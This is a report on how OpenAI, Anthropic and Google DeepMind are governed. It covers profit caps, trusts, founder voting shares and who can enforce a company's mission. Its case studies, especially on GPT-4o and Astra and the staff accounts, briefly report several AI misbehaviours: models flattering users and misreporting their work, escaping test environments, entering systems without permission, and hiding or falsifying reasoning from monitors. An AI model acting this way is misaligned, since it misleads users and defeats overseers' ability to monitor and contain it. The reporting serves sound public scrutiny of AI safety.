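OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more capital, it created for-profit subsidiaries, sold equity in them to investors, and moved its employees into one of them and gave them equity too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the investors' terms. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to limit their returns to at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's website advised them to view a stake "in the spirit of a donation", and one subsidiary's partnership agreement put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of the partners' profits. Investors also had no claim on licences for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

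A cap this high rarely affects decisions, because an investor who expects a tenfold return gains as much from each extra dollar of profit as he would without the cap.

When the cap does matter, it can work against safety. Weiss argues that owners with a limited upside become less willing to give up value today for uncertain gains later, which strict safety standards can require. Suppose an investor has put in $1 billion and his returns are capped at $100 billion. Launching a model now would earn him a certain $80 billion. Delaying it for more safety work would give him an even chance of $200 billion or nothing, because a rival might take the market in the meantime. He would prefer to delay if there were no cap, since the delay would be worth $100 billion on average, but the cap reduces that to $50 billion, so he wants to launch now.

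The result reverses if the early launch has uncertain returns and the delay has certain ones, because the cap then removes the large profit that makes the reckless choice attractive. A profit cap favours the course with more predictable returns, which may or may not be the safer one. Owners can also earn money that the cap doesn't cover. For example, a cloud provider that owns part of an AI company can profit from selling it computing power.

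### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps on returns, so its investors now hold ordinary stock. It argued that it needed conventional equity to raise the money that advanced AI requires, and that a more valuable company would leave the nonprofit with more to spend on its mission.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company. That stake alone would not give it control, but a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

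The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over the restructuring because their states regulate the nonprofit, and they used it to obtain a rule about objectives as well. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance interests as Delaware requires of any public benefit corporation. The safety rule is much stricter than the balancing duty, because a director may not cite lost revenue as a reason to release a dangerous model. However, the rule does not define which decisions count as safety questions. A launch date looks like a commercial matter until somebody raises a safety concern about it, and the people best placed to raise one work for management.

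This rule makes the mission's wording more important. OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The filing for 2024 omits "safely" and the clause about financial return. The new wording is close to that of OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the deletion may not reflect a change of mind. But a director who may consider only the mission could now argue more easily that humanity benefits most from an early release.

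The California memorandum also provides for oversight by the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If they approve it, the launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, which is the weaker of the two defaults in Aghion and Tirole's model.

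Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks they would find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

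The 26 percent stake creates a conflict even for directors who don't want to enrich themselves. It pays for the Foundation's charitable work, so a launch that raises the share price also raises the amount the Foundation can give away. A director could believe that the extra money for medical research justifies a small added risk from a model. The safety rule forbids that trade-off, but others might not know she was making it.

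### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since before it had a product to sell. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose against other interests even on safety questions, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' returns on such questions.

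Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to *Amoral Drift*, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, but trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. This means they don't have to please management to keep their seats.

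Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which also answers O'Reilly's objection to overseers who hold stock options.

The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do it. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act through their directors. The chain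 of authority over releasing a dangerous model is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board.

Even the trust's majority depends on the trustees filling their seats. In early October 2026, they had three directors in place and one seat vacant after a resignation in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, notes that the chief executive breaks ties on the board. With three directors on each side, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote unless the matter involved a conflict of interest for him.

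The trustees' expertise also limits their oversight. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the holders as Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows the AI industry, concludes that this is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees should be able to tell whether a director is honest and capable, but they would have to find directors with the separate skill of judging whether a test would catch a deceptive model. This is the competence problem that Weiss expects when outsiders gain control.

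Since the listing on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders have also held a Class F share through a company they jointly own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders normally decides how to cast that vote. If they cannot agree, it generally follows the split among public stockholders. Issuing new shares does not dilute it. The arrangement starts to wind down after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back without payment.

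Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic justifies its version in the filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share prevents investors from forcing the company towards short-term profit, but it also frees the founders from investors' oversight and sets no objective for them. The share's effect on safety depends on what the seven founders want and how well they judge the risks.

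Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported before the listing, each founder's holding would be worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the pledged donations.

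The pledge reduces a founder's private gain from a higher share price by four-fifths. But a founder who wants to fund good causes still has reason to want a high price, as the OpenAI Foundation does. The pledge also does not reduce the founders' control, since a founder who gives away 98 percent of their shares still has a say over the Class F vote.

### Who can remove Anthropic's trust

Before the listing, the main criticism of the trust was that investors could get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's legal designers defended this power as a safeguard for investors. Using it required a supermajority of stockholders, and the threshold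 would rise as the company's technology grew more powerful.

The listing has changed who holds the votes. Public investors together can never have more than 49.9 percent in a general stockholder vote, so they cannot outvote the founders. They also appear to have lost the ability to dissolve the trust on their own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few matters, including certain protections in the company's structure.

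The trust might still be able to refuse some changes. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shares. The trust agreement was not public at the time, but loops inferred that it had to contain any way of dismantling the trust without the trustees' consent. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus sets conditions for amending Class T that are separate from those for the founders' share.

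If Mowshowitz is right, the power to remove the trust has passed from investors to insiders. This protects the trustees from an investor who finds safety too expensive, but not from the people whose decisions they are supposed to check. In a dispute between the trustees and the founders, the employees are now the main safeguard, because the founders would need their support.

### The ordinary company

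Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation. No trust or foundation elects Alphabet's directors, and its charter does not commit it to a public benefit. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold stock with ten votes a share, which protects them from other investors much as Class F protects Anthropic's founders. Alphabet can change any safety rules that Google DeepMind adopts.

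Alphabet's directors may nevertheless hold back a dangerous model. Weiss argues that even under a strict view of Delaware law, directors can take safety into account if they can plausibly present it as good for long-run shareholder value. Alphabet's directors could usually make that case easily, because a scandal over an unsafe model would cost the company a great deal. Courts rarely second-guess such judgments. A startup can protect its directors further by having investors promise not to sue, and investors who value their reputation in Silicon Valley seldom sue anyway.

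A purpose clause thus adds little to what directors are already free to do. *Amoral Drift* reports that scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant for a board that wants to look after people other than stockholders. The larger difference is that at OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike at Alphabet, someone other than an investor can replace directors who don't want to be careful.

### Who can enforce a mission

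At OpenAI, the Foundation can enforce the mission by dismissing the company's directors, and the attorneys general can act if the Foundation fails to. Usually, only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue over the directors' duties. Attorneys general answer to the public and have no stake in the company's profits, but they depend on others for information about unreleased models and have many other responsibilities.

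Private enforcement of OpenAI's mission has achieved less. Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. His suit did not undo the restructuring, and the Foundation and the public benefit corporation were still in place in November 2026. Private parties with enough money to bring such a case tend, like Musk, to have commercial interests in it.

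Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general has a comparable role. Its purpose clause is enforceable mainly by stockholders who meet the ownership threshold in Delaware law. Listing the company's stock lowered that threshold to $2 million of stock. For an unlisted company valued at $1.5 trillion, it would be $30 billion.

Many investors can therefore sue, but few are likely to win. Delaware applies the business judgment rule to how directors balance interests, so courts do not overturn decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. An investor who thinks the board has sacrificed too much profit for safety has the same right to sue. The trust has one share and no economic stake, so it could hardly meet the threshold for suing, but it can replace directors.

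Nobody has a strong reason to enforce the trustees' own duties. *Amoral Drift* explains that the trust is a purpose trust, which means it was created to serve a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue. According to the company's legal advisers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue. Stockholders might sue trustees who harm the business, but presumably not trustees who tolerate unsafe but profitable decisions.

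| Provision | Remedy | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: profit cap (until 2025) | Objective-setting | The nonprofit, under its contracts with investors |
| OpenAI: only the mission counts on safety questions | Objective-setting | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| OpenAI: Foundation appoints and removes directors | Oversight | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI: safety committee can halt a release | Oversight | The committee and California's attorney general |
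| Anthropic: purpose clause | Objective-setting | Stockholders above the Delaware threshold |
| Anthropic: trust elects most directors | Oversight | The trustees |
| Anthropic: founders' 50.1 percent vote | Neither; it limits investors' oversight | The founders |
| Anthropic: pledges of 80 percent of equity | Objective-setting | Mainly the founders themselves |

Provisions that set a company's objectives have real force only when an overseer backs them. OpenAI's rule on safety questions is strong because the Foundation and two attorneys general can enforce it. Anthropic's purpose clause is weaker in court, and its effect on directors comes mostly from the trust's power to choose them.

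### Pressure from staff and suppliers

Most legal scholars who have studied these structures expect the guardians to do too little. Roberto Tallarita wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that "[e]ven creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need large investments. In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, he argued that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and because their pay often follows the share price. Anthropic's trust, rather than its investors, appoints a majority of the board, but the company still needs investors' money.

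Hart and Zingales described a related process that they called amoral drift. A bidder offers to buy a company and adopt a harmful policy that would raise its profits. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her vote will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and accepts the higher price. Directors who foresee this adopt the policy themselves to keep control. Anthropic has blocked this route, since a bidder who bought every share on the market would still not have the trust's seats or the founders' vote.

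*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have guarded against the wrong group. The chapter focuses mainly on "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also hold a large stake in the company's future profits. AI companies are unusually dependent on scarce researchers and big technology firms, and both groups can get their way without a vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft helped reverse the decision.

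The remedy implied by this argument is to pay staff differently, perhaps with more salary and less stock. A company that did this alone could lose researchers to competitors that still offered equity. The argument also assumes that staff who own stock put its value first. Some researchers join an AI company because they care about safety, and Ouchi's clan control depends on such people. A large block of them could defend the mission against management. Anthropic in effect relies on this by giving employees a vote on parts of its structure, although the Harvard Law Review raises more concern about employees' financial interests than about any other group's.

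Anthropic's finances partly test Weiss's argument about informal control, the influence of whoever supplies a company's money or computing power. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of the filing and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can refuse an investor who demands a faster launch. But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power and expected to need more. Its strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold stock without general voting rights, but Anthropic has to keep revenue growing to meet those commitments, whatever its stockholders want. Weiss's argument therefore still applies in a different form, because Anthropic has become less dependent on investors and more dependent on customers and suppliers.

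His other objection, that unusual structures would deter the capital and talent that responsible companies need, has held up less well. Investors have put very large sums into Anthropic, although it warns them in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. They may have accepted that they could lose some profit, or they may not expect the guardians to make the company give any up, which would be a bad sign for the trust's effectiveness.

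### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the opposite concern, that a company's guardians may harm investors while also defeating their own mission. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity for rewarding guardians, and investors cannot replace them. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" and the combined harm "double trouble".

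The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides created a separate board for the brand, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

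In July 2021 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised counter-boycotts, and the board and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board's attempt to end the Israeli sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee everything it needed to continue them permanently. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

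The conflict continued after the licence. Fortune (2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's has also accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism.

Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman as a second case of double trouble. The board nearly destroyed the company, Altman returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Anthropic, that has combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with the investors' interests. Several successful firms controlled by foundations make poor comparisons, because Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors to conflict with, and the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk has aims that fit well with profit.

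Fried and Reiter accept that three companies are too few to establish how often guardians go wrong. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes they describe. Fried and Reiter also assume that OpenAI's directors acted at least partly for safety reasons, whereas the independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust.

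The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a different lesson, that the fault lay in dividing authority so that each side could undo the other's decisions. The directors could announce the end of the licence, but they could not enforce it, because Unilever controlled the operations and could supply the licensee by another route. On this reading, making the guardians easier to dismiss is only one way to repair the fault. If a safety committee could stop a release and no one could reverse its decision, it would not defeat its own mission in this way. Its mistakes could still do great harm to investors and users.

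Fried and Reiter favour what they call a kill switch, a right for a large majority of investors to dismiss the guardians. They acknowledge that while this reduces the danger of guardians doing too much, it also makes them less able to protect the public. Anthropic's legal designers tried to manage this trade-off by having the threshold for removing the trust rise over time. Investors could correct a failed experiment more easily while the company's models were still fairly weak, and the trust would be harder to remove when the models could do the most harm.

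The founders' new vote changes that design. It relies on seven people who know the technology better than the trustees do, which is the best argument for it on grounds of competence. But they also run the company, and outsiders would find it hard to correct a mistake that all seven share.

Fried and Reiter also warn that competitors without guardians can take whatever business the guarded companies give up. Anthropic appears to share this view. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a commitment to let outside evaluators into the company, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

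## How AI companies have acted when safety and commerce conflicted

Most well-documented conflicts between safety and commerce at AI companies happened at OpenAI. The best known began when its board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The stated objective of OpenAI's nonprofit board was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting investors or staff. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors did so. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details.

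More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

People still dispute the directors' reasons. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board concluded that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, but OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which makes trust and safety hard to separate. If she is right, the directors may not have objected to any particular model, but they could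 not rely on what management told them about any model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority without much real authority.

By Toner's account, a conflict between the chief executive and the board left the board unable to do its job competently, but if the law firm's account is right, the dismissal had little to do with safety.

The staff's motives are also unclear. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. But many also trusted Altman, and the board's silence gave them no reason to trust the directors instead. If the board had named a specific danger, the staff might have been divided. It is much harder to say whether they would also have fought a decision to block an unsafe model, because no release was at stake.

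### Computing power for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received close to 20 percent.

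If these accounts are accurate, this was a conflict problem. OpenAI's managers knew what they had promised, and the team told them it needed more computing power. But a chip that runs alignment experiments can't serve paying customers or train the next model at the same time, so the multitask problem applies to chips as it does to staff time. The other two uses bring revenue or better test scores within months, while alignment research may show no result for years.

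The promise was also weaker than it sounded. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then tripled, keeping the promise in full would have taken less than 7 percent of the new total. Nobody outside the company had a right to figures on how it used its chips.

Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, trace both the superalignment departures and the boardroom crisis to OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit with a for-profit business. They propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee could have helped at OpenAI, because computing power is one of the easier safety commitments to oversee. Directors can read a monthly table of who used the chips even if they cannot tell whether a test would catch a deceptive model.

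### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

In early May, OpenAI published an account that attributed the change partly to a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

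The new version did well on the standard evaluations before the launch, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts, and the people responsible for the launch relied on the evaluation and trial results. The company later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

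The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they could offer only an impression and had no power to stop the launch.

OpenAI's formal process for dangerous models was of little use either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the rollout finished, gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It leaves persuasion to other policies. Flattery does harm gradually, over many conversations, so the framework gave no obvious ground for blocking the update.

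On OpenAI's account, this was mainly a competence problem, since it could have happened without anyone knowingly launching a harmful model. Incentives may still have contributed. Popular answers are good for business, and staff have little reason to look for faults when approval is rising. OpenAI then changed both the objective and the oversight. It said it would adjust training to discourage sycophancy, test for it before launches, and block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good. The last change would have mattered most in April because it needed no new technique.

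### Astra

By the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies had escaped from test environments or entered systems they had no permission to use. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier model in the Astra line because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

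OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the critical level. This gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before anyone had weighed the commercial cost. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra did reach the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would at first get Astra's strongest cyber capabilities. That restriction may well have been a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI stood to gain from the launch and had also written the rule, interpreted it and begun to revise it.

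Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had the information it needed from its own alignment tests, and either Altman or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could have stopped the launch. Public accounts quote the head of safety systems and do not mention a veto by the committee. But the power to veto can affect a decision without being used, if executives withdraw a model because they expect the committee to stop it.

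OpenAI cancelled the model despite competition and the commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation.

But OpenAI gave up less by cancelling the launch than it would have by abandoning the model. It kept the underlying model and continued refining it for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers also have reasons to avoid a coding agent that misreports what it has done. And Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, so releasing one that had failed the company's own tests would also have been legally risky.

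OpenAI has since made it harder to launch a model by default. Its staff now prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and need stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This moves the company towards the stronger of the two defaults in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### What staff told Axios

By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes this to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies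 to stop training new models.

If nobody knows how to control these models, the companies have a competence problem that neither a stricter board nor better incentives can solve directly. Either remedy could still give researchers more time, the board by stopping a launch and the incentives by making people willing to wait. But Mills also reports a fear among staff that executives will choose profits over safety, which is a conflict problem. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

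The report is hard to weigh because none of its sources is named, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the two workforces, and some of those who described the debates work elsewhere. But employees who own stock have a financial reason to keep such worries to themselves. Anthropic's shares first fell below their offer price in premarket trading on the day the report appeared, though the report may not have been the cause.

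Some insiders want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described an unreleased system called Model 2, which it had no plans to sell but was using heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. An overseer whose powers begin at public launch would never review such a model, even if the model wrote much of the company's code.

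OpenAI's staff used their influence to defeat the company's board in 2023, but AI company employees have also pushed for restraint. In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development and drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

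Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such pressure works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and because employers fear losing staff who decide their employer doesn't. Events at OpenAI give this some support. Its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if not for that month's pause. But a threat to resign stops being useful once someone carries it out, and each worried researcher who leaves makes the remaining staff less worried on average and the company slightly easier to run for profit.

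### Decisions that outsiders never see

Companies wrote or commissioned much of this record. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o mistake, described its test results for Astra and published the summary of the review that cleared Altman. Anthropic set out its case against a pause in a 186-page report on its own safeguards. Most of the rest comes from former employees and anonymous sources, who have their own reputations and grievances. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies don't have to publish much.

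The public rarely sees the failures a company prevents. Suppose one company builds ten dangerous models and its staff fix nine before release, while another builds one and releases it. Each has one public failure, although the first company caught 90 percent of its dangerous models and the second caught none. Counting scandals also penalises openness. OpenAI might look worse than Google DeepMind here simply because more of its disputes have become public.

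The effect of a company's objectives is especially hard to judge from public episodes. If an engineer who cares about safety rejects a risky training method, the dangerous model never exists and nobody writes about it, whereas a committee's veto leaves a record. Public episodes therefore probably understate what good objectives achieve. They may also overstate what committees achieve, since a company gains credit by announcing that its safety process worked.

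### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

A researcher can avoid some of this bias by choosing the companies first and then examining their conduct, instead of starting from scandals. Lévesque (2026) does this for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry. She describes each company's legal structure, then assesses its practices against its mission. All three say they want to benefit humanity, and she asks whether their different structures affect what they do.

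*Guest Report on AI Corporate Structure and Mission Accountability* (2026) concludes that AI companies organise themselves around their missions in different ways, but that all of them eventually put financial interest first when it conflicts with the mission. It attributes this to the rising cost of training and running AI systems. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The report predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but will also help outsiders hold the companies to their word through shareholder activism and the disclosures that securities law requires.

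Three companies are enough to support part of Lévesque's argument. A single company that had a structure and still behaved badly is enough to show that the structure does not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team while its profit cap was in force would be sufficient evidence of this.

Measuring how much a company's structure helps would require companies that differ in little else. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in their founders, age, size and sources of money. Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of Google's advertising business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outside investors. If all three behave alike, their structures may have no effect, or the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may be offsetting the effect of their greater need for money.

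Comparing OpenAI's conduct at different times holds more of these factors constant, but not all of them. The company failed to deliver the promised computing power when it had a profit cap, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a year after abolishing the cap. Between those two events, its models became far more dangerous, its agents broke into another company, and two attorneys general gave its safety committee new powers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that removing the cap made OpenAI more careful.

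The shelving is also a problem for Lévesque's claim that financial interests settle every tension. She could reply that OpenAI was protecting its reputation before a stock market listing, which is itself a financial interest. But if every cautious decision counts as long-run self-interest, nothing a company does could contradict her claim.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades more companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.67 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. The other five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17. The same three companies led the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with Anthropic again first.

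This order fits the view that structure helps a little, since the two companies with mission guardians come first. But Meta scored 1.10, which puts it more than three times as far below Google DeepMind as Google DeepMind is below OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta are both part of ordinary corporations controlled by their founders, so something other than legal structure must explain most of the difference between them. The grades also depend partly on structure, because governance is one of the six areas the institute assesses.

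### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Lévesque's explanation resembles a more general argument about capital. Training a frontier model costs more than donors will give, so the money has to come from investors and from the technology firms that supply computing power. These backers expect a return and can take their money elsewhere. A company that gives up profit for safety will raise less money and buy fewer chips, and its best researchers will leave for a rival with more of both. Eventually, the only companies at the frontier will be those that maximise profit, whatever their founders wanted or their charters require. If this argument is right, reformers should work on legislation instead of company structure.

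The *Financial Times* column *AI companies are just companies* argues that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time", up to the limits set by law, and presents this as capitalism working as intended. OpenAI's history fits the column's claim about profit well. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that in December 2024 OpenAI's leaders were already defending the company's restructuring by citing the need for investment.

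The argument depends on fiercer competition than the industry has. In a market with a handful of leading companies, each can usually afford some decisions that don't maximise profit. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can delay a launch by two months and still be first. Investors have also accepted more restrictions than the argument implies, including OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's trust. And safety is often profitable, because a company can lose customers, staff and political goodwill after an accident. A race might make managers more careful for that reason, although it might equally lead them to take more risks.

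If only profit-maximisers survive, frontier companies should delay a model only when the delay costs them little or protects their future profits. Most of the known cases fit this pattern. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released the model the following month, so the company had delayed a free product by a few weeks.

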